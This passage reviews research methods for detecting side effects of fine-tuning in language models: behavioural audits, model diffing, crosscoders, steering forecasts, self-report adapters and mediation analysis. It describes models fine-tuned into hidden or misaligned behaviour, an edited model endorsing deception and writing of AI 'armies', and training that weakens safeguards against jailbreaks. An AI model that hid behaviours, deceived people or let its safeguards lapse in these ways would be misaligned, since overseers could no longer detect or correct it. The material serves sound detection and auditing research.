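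5. Test whether the scores separate the two models, and control the false discovery rate at 5%.
6. Have GPT-5 summarise the surviving hypotheses as a short list of themes.

The measure of separation is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher score than a random answer from the changed model, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(S_1>S_2)+\tfrac12P(S_1=S_2)$$

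Suppose three answers from the original model score 80, 60 and 40, and three from the changed model score 70, 30 and 20. The original model's answer has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. The AUC is about 0.5 for a useless hypothesis and 1 for a perfect one.

If each hypothesis has N scores, half from each model, the AUC of a useless hypothesis varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 1/√(3N). With 120 scores, the standard error is 0.053, so an AUC must reach 0.59 to be significant at the 5% level, before any correction for testing many hypotheses. With 400 scores, the threshold is 0.55.

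### Recovering 36 known personas

Pope and colleagues first tried the procedure on differences they had created. They instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as a person with a given trait, such as narcissism or a belief in Hinduism, and gave the other no such instruction. They ran four audits for each of 36 traits. The results cover only prompts about the other 35 traits, so evidence of the Hindu persona had to come from answers about topics such as wealth or gun rights.

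On average, 34.6 of the 35 hypotheses passed the test. Their mean AUC was 0.94 on new prompts from the same group and 0.88 on prompts from other groups. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether each hypothesis described the hidden trait. At least one did in every audit, and on average 65% of the groups produced a hypothesis that did. Two of the researchers also labelled 60 hypotheses by hand. They agreed with each other on 77% of them, while one agreed with Gemini on 83% and the other on 77%.

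Some traits were recovered much more often than others. A desire to influence the world was recovered in 88% of groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%, probably because Gemini tended to avoid playing that role. Belief in gun rights was recovered in 46%, mostly where the prompts touched on related subjects.

Passing this test is easier than finding a real side effect, because Pope and colleagues picked traits that show up clearly in open-ended text, and an instruction to play a character can affect every answer. The result shows that the procedure can describe a large difference, but not how small a difference it can detect.

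### Three case studies

The next audits compared three pairs of real models, one each for reasoning distillation, knowledge editing and unlearning. Reasoning distillation trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one. The pair for this was Llama 3.1 8B and a version that DeepSeek had distilled. Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a model by altering its weights directly. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge, in this case Llama 2 7B's knowledge of Harry Potter. The table gives averages over three audits of each pair.

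| Change | Prompts | Hypotheses | Validated | AUC, same group | AUC, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Distillation | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Distillation | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Editing | Persona | 135 | 41 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Editing | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Editing | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
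| Unlearning | Persona | 135 | 0 | none | none |
| Unlearning | BOLD | 50 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Unlearning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

(The paper's running text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts for distillation and editing.)

The distilled model stayed on topic, described itself as an AI without goals of its own and consistently rejected harm. The original model often went off topic, spoke as if it were a person and sometimes endorsed deception. Pope and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's larger model, which was trained heavily on human feedback, passed on some of its good behaviour along with its reasoning.

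This change may have other explanations. Pretrained models typically wander off the subject, so almost any training on questions and answers might have produced much of it. The distilled model could also reason for up to 196 tokens before each answer, and the researchers removed this reasoning before judging. Kaplan found that a similar amount of reasoning made the same weights look much better aligned, so some of the difference may come from reasoning during the test.

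Unlearning had almost no detectable effect on answers to Persona and TruthfulQA, even though each hypothesis had 400 scores, compared with 120 for distillation. The damage appeared on BOLD, where the changed model left blanks, gave vague answers and got more facts wrong. It was mild, with a highest AUC of 0.644. A developer who used only the Persona prompts would have missed these problems.

Finding no validated hypotheses on Persona also doesn't rule out a small effect. The correction for multiple testing is strictest when few hypotheses pass, and even with 400 scores, a hypothesis with a true AUC of 0.60 would pass only about half the time.

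### Ten edited facts and a drift towards Albania

The editing case is the clearest example of what a fixed test can miss. Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B. One edit had Abel Seyler living in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died, and another had Mohammad Naseem dying in Tajikistan. The other eight concerned dates, relatives, universities, and when a missile and a class of locomotive entered service.

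Most of the usual checks looked good. Accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36% to 98%. On Persona's yes-or-no test, which measures how likely a model is to answer "Yes" to each statement, scores for the 135 traits changed by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. A check on unrelated facts about similar subjects was less reassuring, averaging 0.80 on a scale where 1 is best.

The free-form answers changed much more. Given BOLD prompts about entertainers, the original model wrote biographies with small factual errors, while the edited model often described them as politicians with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The edited model also brought up Belarus and human rights in answers to unrelated prompts, and turned other ordinary prompts into questionnaires with rating scales and diagnostic labels. Its yes-or-no score for wanting to build other AIs with the same goals moved by about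 one point, but in its free-form answers it wrote about building "armies" of allied AIs.

A yes-or-no test misses such changes because it measures only the first word. Two models can be equally likely to begin with "Yes" and then write entirely different things. The same happened with distillation. The yes-or-no score for narcissism rose by less than 4 points, but a hypothesis about the free answers reached an AUC of 0.90. The original model gave blunt verdicts mixed with anecdotes and flattery, while the distilled model analysed the statement step by step.

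Pope and colleagues think that the edited topics spilled over into other answers and that the edits' question format led to the questionnaires. The first explanation fits three of the ten edits, those about Tirana, Tajikistan (a former Soviet republic) and the Soviet missile. But the other seven have no such link, none of the ten mentions Belarus, and the researchers noticed the pattern only after seeing the answers.

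The evidence for another theme, a greater willingness to justify harm, is weaker because the theme comes from GPT-5's summary, which was not itself statistically tested. The number of validated hypotheses on Persona also varied a lot between the three audits, with an average of 41 and a standard deviation of 12. The choice of judge mattered too. In a separate comparison averaged over the three prompt collections, 29 hypotheses passed with Qwen3-Next-80B as the judge and 14 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

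### What a validated difference proves

Both models in a pair received the same prompts. If they were also tested under the same conditions and differ only in the intervention, a validated hypothesis is evidence that the intervention changed the answers. This is a causal claim about the total effect on these prompts. It doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is true, which feature of the training was responsible, or whether another training run would have the same effect.

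A hypothesis often combines several claims, because more clues help the judge tell the models apart. Suppose the hypothesis is that the edited model mentions Albania and endorses deception. If 40% of its answers mention Albania, the original never does, and the remaining answers are indistinguishable, the judge can reach an AUC of 0.5 + 0.4/2 = 0.70 using only the mentions of Albania. The hypothesis would pass even if the editing had no effect on deception. Pope and colleagues warn that a validated hypothesis need not be an accurate causal account in every clause. A researcher can address this by testing each claim separately on new answers.

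Differences between the three audits of each pair accounted for only 0.02% of the variation in AUC, so the average results are very stable. But all three audits used the same two models, so this figure doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs with different seeds.

### Adding a placebo and repeated runs

A placebo-trained model would show whether the content of the data caused a difference or whether any similar training would have. The audit could include it as follows:

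1. Fine-tune six copies of the base model on the target data and five on neutral data matched in size and format, each with a new seed.
2. Use one of the target copies to generate and validate hypotheses against the base model.
3. Split the validated hypotheses into single claims.
4. Measure how often each claim is true of answers from the base model, the five placebo copies and the five remaining target copies.

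The results might look like this invented example, in which the target data mention Albania:

| Claim | Base model | Copy used for discovery | Other target copies | Placebo copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns prompts into questionnaires | 1% | 17% | 15–20% | 14–19% |
| Brings up Albania | 0% | 15% | 12–20% | 0–1% |
| Endorses deception | 2% | 9% | 1–3% | 1–3% |

Without the extra copies, an audit could report all three as side effects of the data. The extra copies show that any training in this format produces the questionnaire effect, and that only the Albania effect depends on the content. The deception appears in one run and seems to result from its random seed. The developer still shouldn't release that copy, but replacing the dataset probably wouldn't be the right remedy.

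The five copies of each kind are there for a statistical reason. If the content made no difference, every ranking of the copies would be equally likely. With R copies of each kind, the probability that all the target copies score above all the placebo copies is

$$p=\frac{(R!)^2}{(2R)!}$$

The smallest possible p-value is 1/20 with three copies of each kind, 1/70 with four and 1/252 with five. If a researcher tests ten claims at a false discovery rate of 5% and only one is real, that claim's p-value must be 0.005 or less, which takes five copies of each kind. If five of the ten are real, the limit for the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.025, so four copies are enough.

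The best placebo depends on the intervention. For knowledge editing, it could be ten edits in the same question format about people in Peru. If the topic of the edits causes the side effects, this model should drift towards Peru instead of Albania. If the format causes them, both models should produce questionnaires. For the Harry Potter model, researchers could apply the same unlearning procedure to a different series of books. For distillation, they could train on the same questions and final answers with the reasoning removed.

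Most of the extra cost would come from training. Pope and colleagues paid about 9 cents per hypothesis in API fees, so auditing one pair with all 200 hypotheses costs about $18, plus the computing to generate the answers.

### Behaviour that rarely appears in the answers

An audit based on AUC can overlook behaviour that is rare but serious. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two other ways of finding differences between models. In one, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, then summarises the recurring ones. In the other, a separate model reads the answers, and the researchers look for features inside it that activate more often on one model's answers than on the other's. The researchers used both methods to find differences in answers to 1,000 real user prompts, then tested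 the findings on 500 new prompts.

One of the models was Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. This difference appeared in only 3.4% of the new pairs, or about 17, but it correctly identified the fine-tuned model in all of them, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. However, if the judge's scores for the other answers were just noise, the AUC would be only about 0.517, by the same calculation as in the Albania example. An audit with 400 scores per hypothesis would probably miss the difference. Kempf and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting separately how often a difference appears and how reliably it identifies the right model.

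The first method also showed that the fine-tuned model's answers had become much shorter, and a count confirmed that their average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Someone investigating harmful advice might not have thought to check answer length.

The researchers also tested both methods on a Gemma 2 9B model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both missed the assumption but found real side effects, such as shorter, less detailed answers that sometimes broke off or repeated themselves. Few of the prompts could reveal the assumption, and even on those it rarely appeared. A method that uses only the answers can't detect a difference that doesn't appear in them, so the researchers suggest adding prompts chosen for the behaviour of concern, though this helps only when someone already suspects that behaviour.

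*Diff Mining* (2026) takes a step towards detecting hidden changes by comparing the scores that the original and fine-tuned models assign to every possible next token, whether or not they write it. The simplest version counts how often each token is among those whose scores change most. These changes can reveal what a model was fine-tuned for, even when the models are processing text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

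### MNEME: comparing the models' internal features

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks for side effects in the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes while it processes text. The method, MNEME, doesn't need the fine-tuning data. It runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same set of about 200 million tokens of general text or ordinary chat. A small network called a crosscoder then learns to reconstruct both models' activations at one layer from a shared dictionary of roughly 100,000 features, only a few of which are active at a time.

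A regression estimates how much each feature contributes to each model's activations, which shows whether fine-tuning amplified the feature, suppressed it or left it unchanged. A language model then summarizes what the passages that most activate the feature have in common. If many of the suppressed features concern chemistry, for example, MNEME predicts that the fine-tuned model has become worse at chemistry.

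The researchers tried this in three scenarios. In the first, they made three models unlearn hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and computer security. In the second, they used a 7B model trained on insecure code, which gave misaligned answers about 4.7% of the time. In the third, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on seemingly harmless data, either the Alpaca instruction dataset or ten examples that teach absolute obedience. They compared the method with random choice and with GPT-4o's guesses based on the subject of the fine-tuning.

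| Fine-tuning | What MNEME had to identify | MNEME | GPT-4o | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | MMLU subjects that got worse | 92–98% | well below MNEME | 47% |
| Insecure code | MMLU-Pro subjects that got worse | 92.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| Insecure code | harmful behaviour | 68.2% | 27.9% | 49.7% |
| Obedience examples | harmful behaviour | 82.2% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| Alpaca | harmful behaviour | 92.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% |

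The figures are accuracies from the results sections. The paper's introduction gives lower accuracies of up to 95% for unlearning, 85% for harmless data and 50% for misalignment, and does not explain the difference.

The accuracies are also hard to compare. On MMLU-Pro, MNEME identified 63.0% of the subjects that got worse, and 91.5% of the subjects it flagged really had got worse. These numbers fit an accuracy of 92.2% only if about 18% of the subjects got worse. GPT-4o identified 46.2% of the subjects that got worse, with no false alarms. Scored the same way, its accuracy would be about 90%, not 46.2%. MNEME did find more of the affected subjects, but by 17 percentage points, not 46.

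For harmful behaviour, another language model matched the feature descriptions to harmful prompts or answers, and the researchers checked whether fine-tuning had amplified the matching features. Judging by the reported figures, MNEME raised no false alarms in any of these three tests, and its accuracy equalled the share of harmful cases it found. The tests therefore seem to have contained no harmless cases, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. A fairer test would include behaviours that fine-tuning left unchanged.

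Kassem and colleagues call their findings correlational and say that only controlled experiments can attribute a side effect to a particular intervention. Applying the same analysis to a placebo-trained model would be one such experiment. (Whether a changed feature actually produces the behaviour is a question about mechanism, which the next section covers.)

Crosscoders also have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which may change only a few features. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) modified the training to favour directions that differ between the two models. On ten models with known changes, their version reliably found directions responsible for the fine-tuned behaviour.

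### Forecasting side effects with a cross-effect matrix

If side effects follow regular patterns, researchers may be able to predict them from the intended change. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied this for activation steering in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. Instead of fine-tuning the model's weights, steering adds a chosen direction to its activations while it generates text. The direction is the average difference between activations on prompts that express a behaviour and activations on prompts that suppress it.

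The study covered 67 behaviours, from conciseness to detecting harmful intent, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers could reliably steer about 50 of them in each model, and steered each of these at five strengths. A judge model then scored the answers for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Entry M_ij is the average rise in the score for behaviour j per unit of steering towards behaviour i.

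Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the pairs had a significant side effect, and steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. A typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by less than 0.01. One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix.

Many effects between two traits differed depending on which one was steered. Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Forecasts based only on how similar two steering directions are can't predict these differences, because similarity is the same whichever trait is steered.

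Ong and colleagues instead forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j as

$$\hat M_{ij}=\langle Wv_i,\;r_j\rangle$$

where v_i is the steering direction, W estimates how it changes on its way through several layers, and r_j is a linear probe that recognises behaviour j in the activations. Both W and the probes come from ordinary answers without steering, so the forecast needs no trial of the intervention.

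The forecasts were useful but far from precise. For behaviours left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for simple similarity. Two halves of the measured matrix agreed at 0.79 to 0.91, so the forecasts could improve a lot. For the tenth of effects forecast to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

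Copying the side effects of the most similar behaviour already in the matrix worked better, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.52, but this requires measurements of other steered behaviours. A developer who keeps records of past fine-tuning runs might do something similar, though this study did not test that. Fine-tuning changes weights in many layers, and before training there is no single known direction to put into the formula.

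*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to forecast the effects of fine-tuning before any training. On a task called Panda, it predicted that Qwen2.5 32B would show a hidden behaviour in 23.2% of answers, but the rate after training was 63.4%. Checks based on keywords or meaning predicted zero. The forecast therefore gave a useful warning but badly underestimated the size of the effect. It was also faster than training, taking 449 seconds on Qwen3 14B compared with 2,519 for low-rank tuning.

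### Models that report their own side effects

A fine-tuned model may also be able to describe how its behaviour has changed. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) reports that models' self-descriptions matched their actual state after fine-tuning made them misaligned and again after they were realigned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a low-rank adapter that helps fine-tuned models report what they have learnt. In that kind of experiment, researchers deliberately implant the behaviours, so they know the right answers.

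In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) extended the method to changes that may not have been deliberate. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B and gave them 1,523 unsafe requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge scored how fully each answer complied. They used the difference between each fine-tuned model's average score and its base model's as the correct answer to a question about how the model's safety had shifted.

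They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. Their new design processes the effect of fine-tuning separately from the base model's activations. The table compares its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer in the training data, and with that of a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

| Model and test | Most common answer | Classifier | New adapter |
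|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new fine-tuned models | 64.6% | 66.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen, new categories | 43.7% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen, both new | 48.4% | 45.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma, new fine-tuned models | 53.7% | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Gemma, new categories | 45.0% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Gemma, both new | 51.0% | 47.1% | 51.9% |

The case with new models and new categories is closest to a search for unknown side effects. In that case, the adapter did better than always giving the most common answer, by about 8 percentage points for Qwen and less than 1 for Gemma. Without an adapter, the fine-tuned models did worse than random guessing in all six tests. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that the classification results show no clear practical advantage over the classifier. But the adapter can also describe the change in writing, and its descriptions were much better than those from models without one.

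The method still depends on a list of behaviours to test, because the training answers come from fixed safety benchmarks. It can extend to neighbouring categories, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would report an unrelated change, such as a drift towards Albania. The correct answers also reflect the total shift from the base model, including any changes that the developer intended.

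Training a model to report on itself can also have side effects. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own behaviour improved their predictions but also changed that behaviour. It recommends comparing the predictions with the model's behaviour after this training, not before it. A developer who trains an adapter for self-reports can remove it before release, which avoids part of this problem. But the model with the adapter behaves differently from the released model, so the developer still has to check its reports against the released model's answers.

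## Tracing how fine-tuning produces a side effect

An audit can show that fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour without explaining how. The explanation matters to a developer who wants to prevent the change. Suppose that toxic training prompts make a model refuse fewer harmful requests by disturbing its internal representations. Limiting that disturbance would then preserve the refusals even if the prompts stayed in the dataset, but it would not help if the prompts acted in some other way.

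### Direct and indirect effects

A mediator, or intermediate variable, is something that the treatment changes and that changes the outcome in turn. Let M(1) be its value with fine-tuning and M(0) its value without. Let Y(t, m) be the outcome when the training condition is t and the mediator has the value m. The total effect is the average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)). Judea Pearl's definitions, which appear in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), pick out two parts of it:

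$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(1,M(0))-Y(0,M(0))\bigr]$$

$$\text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y(0,M(1))-Y(0,M(0))\bigr]$$

The direct effect is what fine-tuning would do if the mediator kept its old value. The indirect effect is the effect of changing only the mediator to its new value.

In the linear case the two parts add up. If fine-tuning raises the mediator by a, and each unit of the mediator raises the outcome by b, then

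$$\text{total}=\text{direct}+a\times b$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the mediator by 0.5 (a), a one-unit increase in the mediator raises the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils by 0.6 (b), and the direct effect of fine-tuning on that share is 0.1. The total effect is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, or 40 percentage points, and 30 of those points pass through the mediator. If a developer kept the mediator at its old value, the share would still rise by 10 points.

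The direct and indirect effects can fail to add up to the total effect when the treatment and the mediator interact. Suppose the mediator and the outcome both start at zero, and b is 0.6 in the base model but 1.0 in the fine-tuned one, because fine-tuning has also made the model more sensitive to the mediator. Fine-tuning alone raises the outcome by 0.1, the change in the mediator alone raises it by 0.3, and the two together raise it by 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. The direct and indirect effects add up to only 0.4. The other 0.2 appears only when the model is fine-tuned and the mediator has changed. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) credits VanderWeele with a four-way division of the total effect, in which this part is called the mediated interaction.

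The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if a researcher counts the interaction as part of the indirect effect. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) calls this larger indirect effect the total indirect effect, which is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), or 0.5 in the example. Counting the interaction this way raises the share of the effect that passes through the mediator from 50% to 83%. Both figures are correct, so a researcher who claims that a mediator "explains" some percentage of a side effect needs to state which definition they used.

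Estimating these effects from observed data also requires that nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome. Assigning the training data at random doesn't guarantee this, because the researcher hasn't assigned the mediator. For example, if large weight updates both disturb a model's representations and weaken its refusals, the disturbance would predict weaker refusals even if it didn't cause them.

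### Toxic data, internal drift and weaker safeguards

In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) applied mediation analysis to the loss of safeguards. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with low-rank adapters on six datasets, two of which paired harmful requests with compliant answers. They then ran three standard automated tests that try to get past a model's safeguards, and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, averaged over the three tests.

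| Training data | Examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.8% |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% |
| Harmful requests, LAT | 4,948 | 42.5% |
| Harmful requests, Circuit Breaking | 4,994 | 61.7% |

The two harmful datasets clearly weakened the safeguards, with similar effects on a Qwen and a Falcon model. The evidence that ordinary specialist data did so is much weaker. Judging by the percentages, each test used 80 requests, so the legal and cybersecurity models fulfilled only seven more requests than the original model across all three tests. When Pandey and colleagues put 400 harmful requests to the models directly, the legal and cybersecurity models each fulfilled at most three more than the original.

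The researchers measured 13 features of each dataset, including the length, readability, sentiment, vocabulary and toxicity of its prompts or answers. They then ran the mediation analysis on the six features that correlated significantly with attack success.

The mediator was drift in the model's internal representations. Every 50 training steps, the researchers compared the hidden state h (a list of the model's activations) with its value 50 steps earlier:

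$$\Delta_{\cos}(t)=1-\frac{h_t^{\top}h_{t-50}}{\lVert h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_{t-50}\rVert}$$

This value is zero when the state still points in the same direction. The outcome was the success rate of another standard test, which they ran on the saved checkpoints. The table shows their estimates for the two toxicity features, which seem to be on a standardised scale.

| Feature | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect |
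|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt toxicity | 0.82 (p = 0.005) | 0.06 (p = 0.92) | 0.88 (p = 0.047) |
| Response toxicity | 0.10 (p < 0.001) | 0.84 (p = 0.59) | 0.94 (p = 0.039) |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that toxic prompts weaken safeguards by increasing drift, while toxic responses weaken them directly. The second claim doesn't follow from the table, because a direct effect of 0.84 with a p-value of 0.59 is compatible with no direct effect. Only the small indirect effect of response toxicity is statistically significant.

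A more general problem is that the study has only six datasets. The analysis averaged each feature over each dataset, so thousands of training examples yield just six values of prompt toxicity. The p-values for the correlations match a sample of 18, probably because each dataset was counted once for each of the three tests. But testing the same model three times doesn't add datasets. The study found a correlation of roughly 0.7 for toxicity, which would have a p-value above 0.1 with six observations.

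The six datasets also fall into two groups, with average prompt toxicity of about 0.03 in both harmful datasets and below 0.002 in the Alpaca, legal and engineering ones. Any feature that separates the harmful datasets from the rest will correlate with attack success, even if it has no effect on it. There are 15 ways to pick two datasets out of six, so for a feature unrelated to harm, there is a 2 in 15 chance that the harmful datasets have the two highest or two lowest values. With 13 such features, we would expect this to happen by chance for nearly two of them.

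The features were not randomly assigned either. The harmful datasets contain toxic words, but they also teach the model to comply with harmful requests, which could weaken its safeguards even without toxic wording. A better experiment would train several models, with new seeds, on each of two versions of the same requests, one polite and one toxic.

The drift wasn't assigned at random, and it may not be the right mediator. The formula measures how fast the representations are changing, not how far they have moved from the base model. In the last 50 steps, the Alpaca model drifted about 24 times as much as either harmful model, because the harmful models had done most of their changing earlier and then stopped, without returning to where they started.

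The study therefore shows the total effect of training on harmful answers, which is weaker safeguards. Its division of that effect into direct and indirect parts is a hypothesis, which researchers could test in a controlled experiment by changing the model's internal state while it runs.

### TuCo: the part of each layer that fine-tuning added

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025), short for Tuning Contribution, measures how much fine-tuning contributes to a model's processing of a single prompt. The method needs the weights of both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.

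A transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes a hidden state through a series of layers, and each layer adds its output to the state. Let x_l be the state that reaches layer l of the fine-tuned model. TuCo gives this state to the same layer of the pretrained model as well, and splits the fine-tuned layer's output into what the pretrained layer would have added and the remainder:

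$$\mathrm{PTC}_l=f^{\mathrm{PT}}_l(x_l),\qquad \mathrm{FTC}_l=f^{\mathrm{FT}}_l(x_l)-f^{\mathrm{PT}}_l(x_l)$$

PTC is the pretraining component and FTC the fine-tuning component. They add up exactly to the fine-tuned layer's output, whatever the method of fine-tuning. TuCo adds each component up over all the layers and compares the sizes of the two sums at the last token of the prompt:

$$\mathrm{TuCo}=\frac{\bigl\lVert\sum_l\mathrm{FTC}_l\bigr\rVert}{\bigl\lVert\sum_l\mathrm{PTC}_l\bigr\rVert+\bigl\lVert\sum_l\mathrm{FTC}_l\bigr\rVert}$$

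The double bars denote the size of a sum, which is the total of the absolute values of its entries. If the pretraining sum has size 8 and the fine-tuning sum has size 2, TuCo is 0.2.

That doesn't mean fine-tuning caused a fifth of the answer. If fine-tuning changes the state in an early layer, every later pretrained layer receives the changed state and may amplify the change. TuCo counts this amplification as part of the pretraining component, although it wouldn't have happened without fine-tuning. In mediation terms, TuCo therefore leaves out much of fine-tuning's indirect effect through later layers.

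To check that the fine-tuning component affects behaviour, Nuti and colleagues multiplied it by a factor α in every layer:

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+\mathrm{PTC}_l+\alpha\,\mathrm{FTC}_l$$

Setting α to 0 gives the pretrained model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned model. The researchers tried seven values from 0.75 to 1.25 on nine models. They tested the models on the MMLU subjects and on 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personality, politics and religion. For each test, they used some of the questions to choose α and the rest to measure the result.

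Choosing α to increase a model's agreement with the statements raised agreement by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Choosing it to reduce agreement lowered agreement by 2.8 to 25.2 points. Accuracy improved significantly on 71% of the MMLU subjects, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.7 points.

Varying α is an experiment on the mechanism, because the researchers set α themselves and kept everything else the same. It shows that the strength of the fine-tuning component influences behaviour, but it can't isolate the source of one side effect, because α scales all of fine-tuning's changes together. In Llama 2 13B, raising α to 1.25 increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Nuti and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuning data strongly represented those beliefs, but fine-tuning might instead have made the model more inclined to answer "yes", or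 to agree with any mainstream view.

TuCo was higher on chat than on ordinary web text, as expected. It was usually lower on prompts that got past a model's safeguards than on prompts that didn't, although two of the six models showed this weakly or not at all. Nuti and colleagues suggest that the successful prompts work partly by weakening the influence of fine-tuning. This is plausible, but the successful and unsuccessful prompts also differed in other ways. Lowering α while keeping the prompt the same would test this more directly.

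Like the divergence between output probabilities, TuCo does not measure the direction of change, because its formula uses only the sizes of the two sums. A researcher who wants the direction has to look at the fine-tuning component itself, before the formula reduces it to a single number.

A high TuCo value also may not mean that fine-tuning changed the answer much. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts that contained increasing numbers of refusal examples and ended in a harmless question. TuCo rose with the number of examples, while a similar measure based only on the models' final states fell at first. During that initial fall, fine-tuning contributed more to the computation inside the model but changed its output less.

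### Copying internal states from one model to another

An older method changes specific parts of the model's computation rather than all of it at once. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) used it in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to study a beneficial side effect. Training Llama 7B on arithmetic had improved its entity tracking, the ability to identify which object is where.

Each test prompt put seven objects in seven labelled boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and then asked what one of the boxes contained. The base model was right 66% of the time and two versions trained on arithmetic 82%. Vicuna, a version trained on conversations, scored 67%, which suggests that the gain didn't come from fine-tuning as such. (The conversations were not a matched placebo, though.)

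The researchers first looked for the circuit, the set of components inside the base model that does this task. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads, which move information from one word to another. To test it, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average value, so that those heads carried no information about the particular prompt.

| Model | Whole model | Circuit alone |
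|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna (conversations) | 67% | 65% |
| Goat (arithmetic, low-rank adapter) | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat (arithmetic, all weights) | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0% or 1%. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly improved an existing mechanism, since the base model's circuit recovers at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. This conclusion is fair for total accuracy but less so for the gain from fine-tuning, because the arithmetic models gained 16 points and the base model's circuit alone accounts for only 6 or 7 of them. The rest of the gain depends on other components. When the researchers searched for circuits in the arithmetic models directly, they found larger ones of 175 heads that included most of the original circuit.

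They then introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. Both models receive the same prompt. The researcher records the output of chosen attention heads in the fine-tuned model, copies it into the same heads of the base model, and lets the base model finish its computation. If the base model now does better, those heads account for part of the improvement.

In the notation above, this measures Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the indirect effect through the chosen heads. The researcher sets the mediator directly, so the comparison doesn't need the assumption that nothing else influences both mediator and outcome. Copying states from the base model into the fine-tuned one instead would give the version of the indirect effect that includes the interaction.

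Copying parts of the circuit from the arithmetic models improved the base model. The circuit passes along the position of the right object in the prompt, and a final group of heads uses that position to look up the object. Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuned models handling the position better.

The method works only if the two models represent information in similar enough ways for the copied numbers to mean the same thing in both. That was true here, but after heavier training a patch might fail because the models no longer match, even if the chosen heads are important. The task was also easy to analyse because each prompt has a single correct word as its answer. Sycophancy or hostility can take many forms, so a circuit for them would be harder to find.

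### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

A more recent method looks for the effect of fine-tuning in text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They recorded the activations of a middle layer, h, at each of the first five tokens, and averaged the difference over the N samples:

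$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(h^{\text{tuned}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\bigr)$$

Here j is the token's position. This method only takes an average, so unlike MNEME, it doesn't need to train a separate network. Existing tools can translate the average into words.

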